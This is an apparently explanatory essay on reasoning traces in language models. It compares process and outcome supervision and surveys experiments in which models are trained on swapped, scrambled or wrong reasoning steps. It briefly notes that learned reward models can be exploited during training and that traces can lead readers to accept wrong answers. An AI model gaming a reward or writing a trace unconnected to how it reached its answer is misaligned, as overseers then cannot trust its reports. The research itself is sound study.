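# What training on meaningless reasoning steps implies for process supervision and readable reasoning

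## Reasoning traces, how they are supervised, and what can be right or wrong about them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. For a mathematics problem, it usually looks like a worked solution that sets up quantities and computes from them line by line until it reaches the result. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade traces, divides a model's work into the query, the trace and the answer, and divides the trace into steps. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention. Many researchers split traces at sentences or blank lines, which can produce steps of uneven size.

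The trace is the raw text, which users of commercial models do not always see. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, hides this text and sometimes shows a tidied summary, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, prints all of it, often pages for a simple problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between trace and summary in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They also object to the name "reasoning trace", which they argue suggests that the text resembles the steps of a person at work. They prefer "intermediate tokens", tokens being the word fragments that a model reads and writes one at a time. Their objection is reasonable, since it is an open question whether the text records how the model reached its answer, but the usual name does no harm if it is used only as a label for the text.

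Writing a trace often helps a model, partly because of how the model is built. To produce a token, it sends its input once through a fixed number of layers, and a single pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose depth grows with the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that writes down a partial result can read it back on the next pass, so the number of steps can vary with the difficulty of the question. The paper cites a theoretical result that an idealized version of the transformer, the standard design for language models, can simulate any computation of t steps if it is given t written steps. The theorem concerns what a model could do with its written steps, and a trained model may use them quite differently.

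### The salt-marsh problem

Ordinary traces are hard to check because no program can reliably verify free prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using iGSM, which generates artificial school problems and records each quantity and the others needed to compute it. iGSM does all its arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16.

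One of their problems concerns manatees in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut, and the generator knows no anatomy). The number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in a manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Another sentence, about walruses in an estuary, has no bearing on the question, which is how many organs the marsh contains. The correct trace has five steps:

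- ilea in each manatee: 18
- manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands in each manatee: the same number, 21
- organs in each manatee: glands plus ilea, 21 + 18 = 16
- organs in the marsh: manatees times organs in each, 21 × 16 = 14

The fourth step would be wrong if the model added the number of ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of glands in a manatee. The numbers of manatees and glands are both 21, so the step would still compute 21 + 18 = 16, and the last step would still give the right answer, 14. In iGSM's notation, which gives each quantity a letter, the only visible difference would be an A where there should be a Q. The checker would still reject the step because it compares the quantities a step uses with the quantities the problem prescribes, and ignores whether their values agree.

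The slip would not be an error if the model had deliberately substituted manatees for glands, because the problem states that the two are equal in number. But the trace contains no sign of a substitution, and a model that had simply picked up the wrong 21 would write exactly the same line. Changing the problem would distinguish the two cases. If each manatee had 6 salivary glands, it would have 6 + 18 = 1 organ, modulo 23, and the marsh would have 21. A model that still added manatees to ilea would get 14.

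A trained model does make this slip. In one trace that Puduppully and colleagues print, the model should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of the owl's cells instead. The result was still correct because both numbers were 0. Although the model had been trained only on correct traces, it gave 256 right answers with faulty traces on problems of twenty operations. In 130 of these, the wrong input left the value unchanged.

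### How a model learns to write a trace

Fine-tuning on example traces teaches a model by imitation. Developers collect problems, each with a trace and an answer, and adjust the model so that it gives that text a higher probability, token by token, when it sees the problem. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, people can write the traces, a search algorithm can log its own run, or a language model can produce many candidates from which a filter keeps some. The filter may check every step or only the final answer. If it checks only the final answer, the trace containing the manatee slip enters the training set as a good example.

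Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to supply a trace. The model makes its own attempts, a program compares the final answers with the known ones, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek gave the model a template with separate markers around the reasoning and the answer. It rewarded correct answers and adherence to the format, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples and then returned to reinforcement learning. Many developers now combine fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a similar order.

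DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has the model write a group of attempts at the same question and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive result become more probable, and those with a negative result become less probable.

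R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. If 4 of them receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0, each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt is exactly average, and the question gives the model almost nothing to learn from, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. When the reward depends on the answer alone, GRPO assigns the same score to every token in an attempt. In the manatee example, the faulty fourth step therefore gets the same +1.73 as the four sound steps, and training reinforces all five.

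### Judging answers and judging steps

Outcome supervision rewards or corrects only the final answer, while process supervision also judges the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task. In one of its examples, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model computed 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied, and got 12. Outcome supervision would reward this solution because the answer is correct, even though one step is false.

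Uesato and colleagues use "process-based" broadly, including fine-tuning on human-written solutions because the training text specifies every step. This usage is awkward when examples are selected by their final answers, since the model then learns to imitate steps that nobody has judged. Where steps may be wrong, it is more helpful to reserve "process supervision" for training in which a person or program evaluates the steps themselves.

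Evaluating reasoning steps by hand is slow and expensive, so developers train another model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a trace. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such a model usually learns to predict a label (correct, neutral or incorrect) at each step boundary. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gathered 800,000 such labels from people, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and supervised each solution only as far as its first mistake. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose such a model gives the four sound manatee steps 0.99 each and the faulty one 0.1. The solution then scores a little under 0.1, even though it would pass a check of its final answer. Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of many finished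 solutions, but not to train the model that wrote them, so their results concern how well the reward model judges solutions.

Training can also use step scores directly. *DeepSeekMath* gives a process-supervised form of GRPO, in which each step has its own reward and each token receives the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. A low score for the fourth manatee step therefore lowers the sum for the first four steps but not the fifth. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a simpler rule. The process reward is the proportion of correct steps, and the total reward is λ × process + (1 − λ) × outcome. If iGSM's checker scores the steps, four of the faulty trace's five are correct. With equal weights, that trace receives 0.9, compared with 1 for a flawless trace. With a process weight of 0.1, the difference would be only 0.02.

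All this depends on reliable labels for steps, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats getting them without exhaustive human work as the central challenge for process reward models. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by estimating each step's value from the final answers that follow it. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish training data on whether a step is correct from training data on whether it tends to lead to the right answer, though models trained on either are called process reward models. A model trained only to predict success would probably not give the manatee slip a low score, because the right answer follows from it in one line. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models can be exploited in large training runs.

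### Five properties that come apart

People often use one word, such as "faithful", to praise different properties of a trace. Five properties need separate names. A trace is useful if writing it improves the model's answers. It is valid if every step is correct for the problem the trace accompanies, and legible if a competent reader can follow it, whether or not it is valid. It is causally important to the degree that the model's answer depends on its content. It is sufficient if a reader could recover the answer from it without seeing the question.

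Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure the causal importance and sufficiency of reasoning traces in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. To test causal importance, they cut the trace short at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and measure how much the probability of its answer changes. To test sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace, give the rest to another model both with and without the question, and check whether the two replies agree.

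A reader can therefore judge a trace's validity, legibility and sufficiency from the question and the trace alone. Reading cannot establish the trace's usefulness or causal importance, because these are facts about the model.

Two stranger traces for the salt-marsh question show the separation more clearly. Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on swapped traces, where each problem is paired with the trace of a different problem. Given a question about the bones of a shark, one such model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, arrived at 0, and then gave the correct answer, 11. Suppose the same lines followed the salt-marsh question and the model then answered 14. The lines would be easy to follow and their arithmetic would be correct, but they would have nothing to do with manatees, and a reader who saw only the trace would conclude that the answer was 0.

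The same researchers trained other models on traces with a scrambled opening. For the salt marsh problem, the first two steps become a block that starts "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum Def Salt", and the other three steps follow intact. Nobody can read the block and the checker cannot parse it, but it still contains the values 18 and 21. In a trace one of these models wrote for a different problem, the readable steps used two values from the scrambled part, and both were correct. The scrambled text plainly helped, since these models solved 75% of fifteen-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace.

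| Trace for the salt-marsh problem | Valid | Legible | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five correct steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Fourth step uses manatees in place of glands | no | yes | yes |
| Lines about canned peas and broth | no | yes | no |
| First two steps scrambled, the rest intact | no | no | yes, from the intact steps |

Validity guarantees little else about a trace. A trace that correctly records 2 walruses in each estuary and then stops contains no false step, but it is neither useful nor sufficient. A valid trace that reaches the quantity in the question is also sufficient, which is nearly the only implication that holds among the five properties. Even then, the model may not have used the trace to get the answer. It may be able to work out five small sums within its layers before it writes anything. Models trained on swapped traces must do something similar, since they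 answer nearly all problems of this size correctly even though their text contains nothing relevant. A model with the same ability could write the five correct steps, and its trace would be valid, legible and sufficient but have no causal importance. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning.

An exact checker tests only the properties it was built to test. iGSM's checker confirms that a step uses the right quantities and that its arithmetic is correct, but not that it combines the quantities in the right way. It passed one trace that is invalid under the strict definition because it multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile, which gave 22 instead of 20.

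A trace can be useful without being valid or legible, as the scrambled one shows. Kambhampati and colleagues report that R1's long, meandering traces were better training material for smaller models than more orderly ones, although human readers rated them the least interpretable. Even when a trace is useful, its content may not matter. In earlier experiments, rows of meaningless filler tokens could do almost as well as a written chain of thought on a synthetic task whose parts a model can work on in parallel, but not on tasks that need one step after another. The filler helps there by giving the model more tokens to compute over.

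A causally important trace can still be harmful. Suppose the model makes a mistake in the second manatee step and writes 3 + 18 = 20. If it then relies on the trace, it will calculate that each manatee has 15 organs and answer 1, when it would have done better to ignore the trace. A model may also depend on steps too vague for an outsider to retrace, so a causally important trace is not necessarily sufficient.

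Sufficiency is the easiest of the five to overrate. Yu and colleagues call their measure permissive, because a trace can omit necessary steps and still point to a single answer. The trace with the wrong 21 passes, and the reader in that test can't catch the error because that requires comparing the trace with the question, which the reader isn't given. A correct answer also doesn't show that the steps before it are valid, and this isn't limited to toy problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a rate of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

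Process supervision can most directly improve the validity of the steps. People or a second model look for errors such as the A that should have been a Q, even when the solution's final answer is right. Yet on some tasks, models trained on traces far worse than this one answer about as well as models trained on correct traces. This raises the question of what supervising the steps adds if training tolerates invalid ones.

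## What happens when models are trained on wrong or irrelevant steps

Researchers have damaged training traces by giving each problem the trace of another problem, scrambling or removing steps, corrupting the numbers, and keeping only attempts that reached a wrong answer. Some of these changes barely reduce a model's accuracy, while others leave the model worse than it was before training. Comparison with a model trained on correct traces shows how much accuracy the damage removes, and comparison with a model trained on answers alone shows whether the damaged traces are of any use. The second comparison makes some of the best-known results look less surprising.

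### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so everything they learned about mazes came from the training data. Each of the 500,000 examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path from start to goal.

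The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. At each turn, A* explores the listed cell with the lowest sum of steps taken from the start and estimated steps left, where the estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It then adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and it stops when the cell it picks is the goal. A checker can replay such a log and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or exploring a cell that was never on the list. It also rejects a log that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

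To make the swapped data, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the logs among the mazes but kept each maze paired with its correct path. The model therefore learned to write a search of an unrelated maze, with a different start and goal, and then give the right path for the maze in the question. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model gave a legal path to the goal, with a column for each method of generating mazes. The first three methods produce mazes without loops, while the last two allow loops and open spaces.

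| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

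On Wilson mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, although none of the traces the swapped model wrote were valid. Its 3.4-point lead over the model trained on correct traces means little, because changing the random starting weights can shift accuracy by more than that. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the correct-trace training on Searchformer-style mazes from different weights, accuracy on those mazes changed by 8.7 points, from 56.2% to 64.9%. The advantage of swapped traces on Searchformer-style mazes is more convincing, because the swapped model scored 89.1%, then 86.8% from different starting weights and 86.4% with a different shuffle of the traces.

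Models trained on swapped traces also did better than those trained on correct ones on some out-of-distribution mazes, which differed in kind from the training mazes. The difference was clearest on the Drunkard's Walk caves, where the Searchformer-style models scored 95.4% with swapped traces and 62.1% with correct ones. But neither of the Wilson models that wrote traces could solve Searchformer-style mazes.

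Swapping only some of the traces was worse than swapping all of them. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every trace swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent more than they need to be correct. One plausible reason is that a model can learn either to read the path off its trace or to disregard the trace, but a mixture forces it to learn both and when to do each.

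Havrilla and Iyer (2024) had already found a similar dip in a very different task in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on addition problems with worked steps, after deleting some of the lines. Accuracy fell to 60% when each line had a 75% chance of deletion, but was 91% when they deleted every line, leaving only the answer. The dip matters in practice because real training sets usually mix good and bad traces, and few resemble the uniformly swapped set at the favourable end of the curve.

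The benefit of swapped traces disappears in a model that can learn the task without them. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, which had already learned from a large body of general text. They wrote the A* logs out in English and used 50,000 Wilson mazes. On new Wilson mazes, the model scored 99.7% after training on answers alone, 100.0% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. In the same order, the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6% on depth-first mazes, and 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1% on Drunkard's Walk caves. Compared with training on answers alone, swapped traces gave no benefit on Wilson mazes and lowered the score on the caves by 23 points. Valmeekam and colleagues regard these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped training lifts the model far above the 1.3% it scored on Wilson mazes before fine-tuning, though training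 on answers alone lifts it just as far.

Results on grade-school mathematics are similar and show the effect of difficulty more clearly. Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from random weights on iGSM problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested them on new problems of that size and on harder ones. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its scrambled rows are for models trained on traces with an unreadable opening, as in the salt-marsh example.

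| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 10 | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 90.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
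| Swapped | 81.7 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model, which always writes about the wrong problem, averaged 81.7%, compared with 87.6% for the model with no trace. Short problems make up most of that test set, which raises both averages. The swapped model solved practically every problem of up to four operations, but its accuracy fell to 82.3% at seven operations, 56.7% at nine and 19.9% at fifteen. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because a single zero carries through every later multiplication, so the 19.9% reflects little skill. The model with no trace did better at every length from five to fifteen operations. A model given traces from other problems with the right number of operations did no better than the swapped model, averaging 81.4%.

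Puduppully and colleagues suggest why swapped traces generalize in mazes but not in their iGSM problems. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout on the same grid, whereas a harder iGSM problem requires more calculations in sequence. This may well be right, but models trained only on answers also scored 10.0% on Wilson mazes and 87.6% on the mathematics, so an irrelevant trace had much more room to improve the score in the mazes.

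Evidence from traces written in ordinary language is mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. Each trace named the type of question and quoted the fact needed to answer it. In the wrong traces, both parts were wrong, but the final answer was still correct. One question asked where else Morus Hasratyan was employed while he worked for Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on wrong traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia.

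Bhambri and colleagues compared training on correct traces with training on wrong ones seven times, across three datasets and three models, and wrong traces did better in three of the comparisons. Relative to correct traces, wrong ones did best on questions about overlapping events (63.9% against 52.9%) and worst on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises (86.2% against 94.4%). However, training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, and if correct traces don't help with a task, we learn little from finding that wrong ones do no harm.

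The results on real search queries were more revealing, at least for the model Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 3.4% after training on answers alone, 26.3% with correct traces and 20.3% with wrong ones, so the wrong traces kept about three quarters of the gain. On the same queries, Llama-3.2-1B scored 33.4% with answers alone, 33.7% with correct traces and 28.9% with wrong ones, so for that model wrong traces were worse than none.

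### Scrambled, missing and misplaced steps

A scrambled trace still contains information about its own problem, and this makes a large difference. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, scrambling the first 10% of sentences caused no measurable loss even at 23 operations, although it put 21% of the tokens out of order. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model did much better at fifteen operations than the model trained without traces, but was still about 24 points behind the model trained on correct traces. With half scrambled, it beat the model trained without traces only within the range of the training problems. Training on completely scrambled traces was much worse than training without traces.

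In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on reasoning steps in damaged order. They started with 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that produces long traces with revisions and changes of approach. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper reports 56.7% for the first figure, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.) They then altered the long trace in each example and left the written solution after it unchanged. The drops below are in percentage points from 66.3%.

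| Damage to the steps | A third of steps | Two thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in random order | 4.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Deleted | 4.0 | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 2.6 | 14.3 | 21.8 |

The model averaged 44.5% when every step was replaced, almost ten points lower than before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, solved far more Wilson mazes after fine-tuning on fully swapped traces than before. The results may differ because each swapped trace is a coherent solution to some problem, while the replacement steps came from many different solutions. The models also learned to write incoherently. Some introduced a "Case 2" without a Case 1, and models trained on reordered steps began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

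Deleting every step of the long trace comes close to training on bare answers, which the experiment did not test. Those examples still included the written solution and its explanation, and the model trained on them scored 49.5%, also lower than before fine-tuning. The gain therefore came from the long traces, and the order of their steps was part of what made them useful.

### Wrong numbers in an intact argument

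Li and colleagues found that errors inside the steps did much less harm. They replaced digits at random, producing errors such as "1+1=3", and left the surrounding argument unchanged. Replacing half of the digits lowered the average score by 2.1 points, and replacing 70% lowered it by 4.3. When they replaced all of them, the average fell to 2.7%. They also removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but", in case these words were what led the model to check its work, and the average fell by only 3.3 points.

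Simple arithmetic helps explain the sudden collapse. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, 30% because it was left unchanged and 7% by chance. Each of the nine alternatives appears only 7% of the time. Over thousands of examples, the right digit is still by far the most common, so a model trained to predict the most likely next token can still learn it. If all the digits are random, every digit is equally common, and the model can't learn which one is right.

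Content also mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments, so their summary, "structure, not content", is too strong. Changing all the digits, which is a change of content, did the most damage. Damaging the structure of a third of the steps lowered scores about as much as the milder changes of content did. Several of the differences are also tiny in absolute terms. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves its score by 3.3 points. Their contrast does hold for heavier damage, since reordering two thirds of the steps lowered scores by 9.1 points, about twice as much as randomizing 70% of the digits.

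A wrong number is easy to tolerate only if later steps don't use it. If a model miscounts the salt marsh's 21 manatees as 20, the error stays in that step as long as the model keeps calculating with 21, but calculating with 20 makes every later step that uses the count wrong.

Havrilla and Iyer tested both kinds of error on tasks whose solution steps a program could generate. When they corrupted digits in finished traces, the model still learned addition perfectly with 70% of the digits altered in every example, but learned nothing at 90%. When they corrupted values during the calculation, so that later steps used them, a corruption rate above 50% destroyed performance on addition, mixed arithmetic and finding the median of a list. At a rate of 30%, the model already failed to reliably learn the division by two that some medians require. They suggest that a model can use several earlier steps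 to override a wrong one, which no longer works if the error has spread to all the steps after it.

### Traces that end in wrong answers

In the experiments with swapped traces, every training example still ended with the right answer. Li and colleagues ran a harsher test by training only on failed attempts, whose final answers are also wrong. With the same number of examples, the average score fell by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points.

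Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other. On mathematics benchmarks, models trained on the wrong-answer set reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct-answer set. Because the models already had some of that accuracy before training, it is fairer to compare the improvements, and the wrong-answer set gave 94.7% of the improvement that the correct-answer set gave. On tests of science, general knowledge and coding, scores from the two kinds of training differed by about one point.

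Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the problems used for training rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on the failures and to 36.4% after training on the successes, so the models did not simply memorize the wrong answers. Adding failures to a small set of successes also helped. A smaller model averaged 20.4% after training on only 512 successful traces and 26.4% after five failures were added for each success, although the larger set also gave the model more text to learn from.

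These failed solutions are much better than you would expect from their wrong answers. A long solution can be sound for dozens of lines and fail because of one slip, and the labels record only whether the final answer was right. The failed set also probably has a larger share of hard problems, which may be more useful for training. The experiment shows that filtering traces by their final answer achieves little here, but not that a model can learn from reasoning that is wrong from start to finish.

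Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, come closer to testing that. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. The best accuracy reached during training was 17% with correct solutions written by people, 23% with solutions by a larger Gemma model that ended in correct answers, and 19% with solutions by the larger model that ended in wrong answers. They read ten of the larger model's solutions of each kind and found that six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems and four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

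They then had the larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached correct answers. Accuracy fell to 18% when a quarter of the mixture was nonsense, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% with only nonsense. The untrained model scores 12% without example solutions in its prompt, so training on pure nonsense made it worse. Training on ordinary failed attempts worked about as well as training on the mixture that was one quarter nonsense.

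Tolerance also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model scored 40% after training on failed attempts, slightly higher than the 38% it scored after training on successful ones. On Countdown, where a model must combine three or four given numbers to hit an exact target, it scored 16% after training on failed attempts and 36% after training on successful ones. Two other models showed similar gaps on Countdown. Chandra and colleagues point out that Countdown needs a precise sequence of operations, so an almost correct sequence misses the target.

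### Bad traces that end in correct answers

Filtering by the final answer can also let in harmful traces. Developers sometimes show a model the correct answer and ask it to write the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these traces with ones written without seeing the answer, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Training on traces written by a model that had seen the answer lowered scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that state the answer early and then justify it instead of deriving it. Telling the model that writes the traces to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

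Every statement in a trace damaged this way could be true, and a checker that looks at one step at a time might well pass it. But the student model learns from it to state an answer before working it out, a habit that fails on a new problem where nobody has supplied the answer.

*EntroCoT* (2026) provides more direct evidence against tolerating bad steps. Its method divides reasoning traces at the points where the model was most uncertain about how to continue, then filters out traces that have a correct answer but wrong intermediate steps. Fine-tuning on the remaining traces gave better accuracy than fine-tuning on the full dataset, so wrong steps in ordinary mathematical data did reduce accuracy.

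### Which damage models tolerate

There are several explanations for the remaining accuracy. Yu, Liang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to organize knowledge it already has into long, orderly work. They found that training on problems a model could already solve helped almost as much as training on a random selection. Chandra and colleagues emphasize the correct steps within failed attempts and the text's similarity to what the model itself would write. Rewording the human solutions in a model's style raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20%. Neither explanation easily covers models trained from random weights on swapped traces, because these models have no prior knowledge to organize and none of the steps in their training traces fit the problem. For these models, Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the trace acts as an addition to the prompt that makes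 a correct answer more likely, regardless of what it means to a reader. A swapped A* log is also a legal search of some maze, so it could still teach a model how mazes work in general.

Models tolerate isolated mistakes in otherwise sound reasoning more broadly than other flaws. Pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters learned nearly as well from traces with such mistakes as from correct ones on competition mathematics, coding and science questions. Countdown is the clear exception. Models no longer tolerate flawed traces when errors carry forward into later steps, when most steps are missing or out of order, or when the reasoning is nonsense throughout.

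Training on traces from other problems did little harm on school mathematics problems of up to about seven operations, most of which the model could answer with no trace. At ten operations, the model trained on these swapped traces had 36.6% accuracy, while the model trained on correct traces still had 100%. Models trained on irrelevant traces did much better than models trained without traces only on the mazes, and only when they were trained from random weights. For process supervision, this means correcting occasional errors in the training traces may add little accuracy. Correct steps help most on problems too long for the model to solve without writing out steps.

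## The arguments for supervising steps and the assumptions they need

If a model can learn from wrong steps, paying people to correct them looks like a waste of money. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers, but they argue that the trace need not mean anything to a reader and may sound like human reasoning only because the training data contain so much of it. They would train traces purely for the accuracy of the answers, even if the traces then stopped being language, and would decide whether to trust a solution by checking the solution itself. They also warn that traces can mislead. In a study by some of the same researchers, people who could not verify an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the trace or a summary of it.

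How much the results on meaningless reasoning steps weaken the case for process supervision depends on its purpose. Advocates have wanted it to train better problem solvers, to justify trust in answers that nobody can check, and to stop models from reaching good results by bad means. These aims require different things from a reasoning trace, and only the last requires the model to reach its answer through the trace.

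### Training better problem solvers

The argument from learning has three premises:

1. A label on each step shows where a solution goes wrong, while a label on the answer shows at most that something did.
2. A model that learns to prefer correct steps will solve more problems.
3. Developers can get accurate step labels, and a model cannot raise its score on them without improving its steps.

Therefore, process supervision produces better problem solvers than outcome supervision.

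Lightman and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this. They had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and compared ways of choosing one solution per problem. Their process reward model, trained on human labels for steps, chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, did worse and was only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

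That comparison was uneven because the outcome model had about ten times as much training data, and most of the step labels came from wrong-answer solutions that an earlier process reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test with smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole, and a third set of labels came from checking final answers. Step labels produced the best reward model at every amount of data tested. Whole-solution labels came second and final-answer checks came last. Those checks pass faulty solutions that reach the right answer.

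Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to their precision. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a label that only marks an attempt as a failure adds little information, much less than one showing that the first six steps were right and the seventh was wrong.

The second premise is that preferring correct steps makes a model solve more problems. The experiments with wrong training steps suggest that removing isolated mistakes does little for accuracy, although correct steps matter more as problems get longer. But those models learned by imitating traces, whereas Lightman and colleagues trained a judge of solutions. A judge must be able to spot the occasional mistakes that a model can tolerate in the traces it learns from. A better judge might train a better problem solver, but Lightman and colleagues did not test that, and Uesato and colleagues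 had found that process and outcome supervision gave similar rates of wrong answers on school problems.

In theory, the value of step labels depends on how much the solutions in the training data overlap. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider developers who know only the total reward of each solution, where the total is the sum of unknown rewards for its steps. The developers can choose step rewards whose sums fit the totals, much as you could work out the price of every item in a shop from enough receipts that list the items but print only the total. When they use these rewards to predict how well a new model will do, the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

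√(H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a step in a given situation to how often the data contain that step in that situation. If C stays moderate, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by a factor that grows only polynomially with H.

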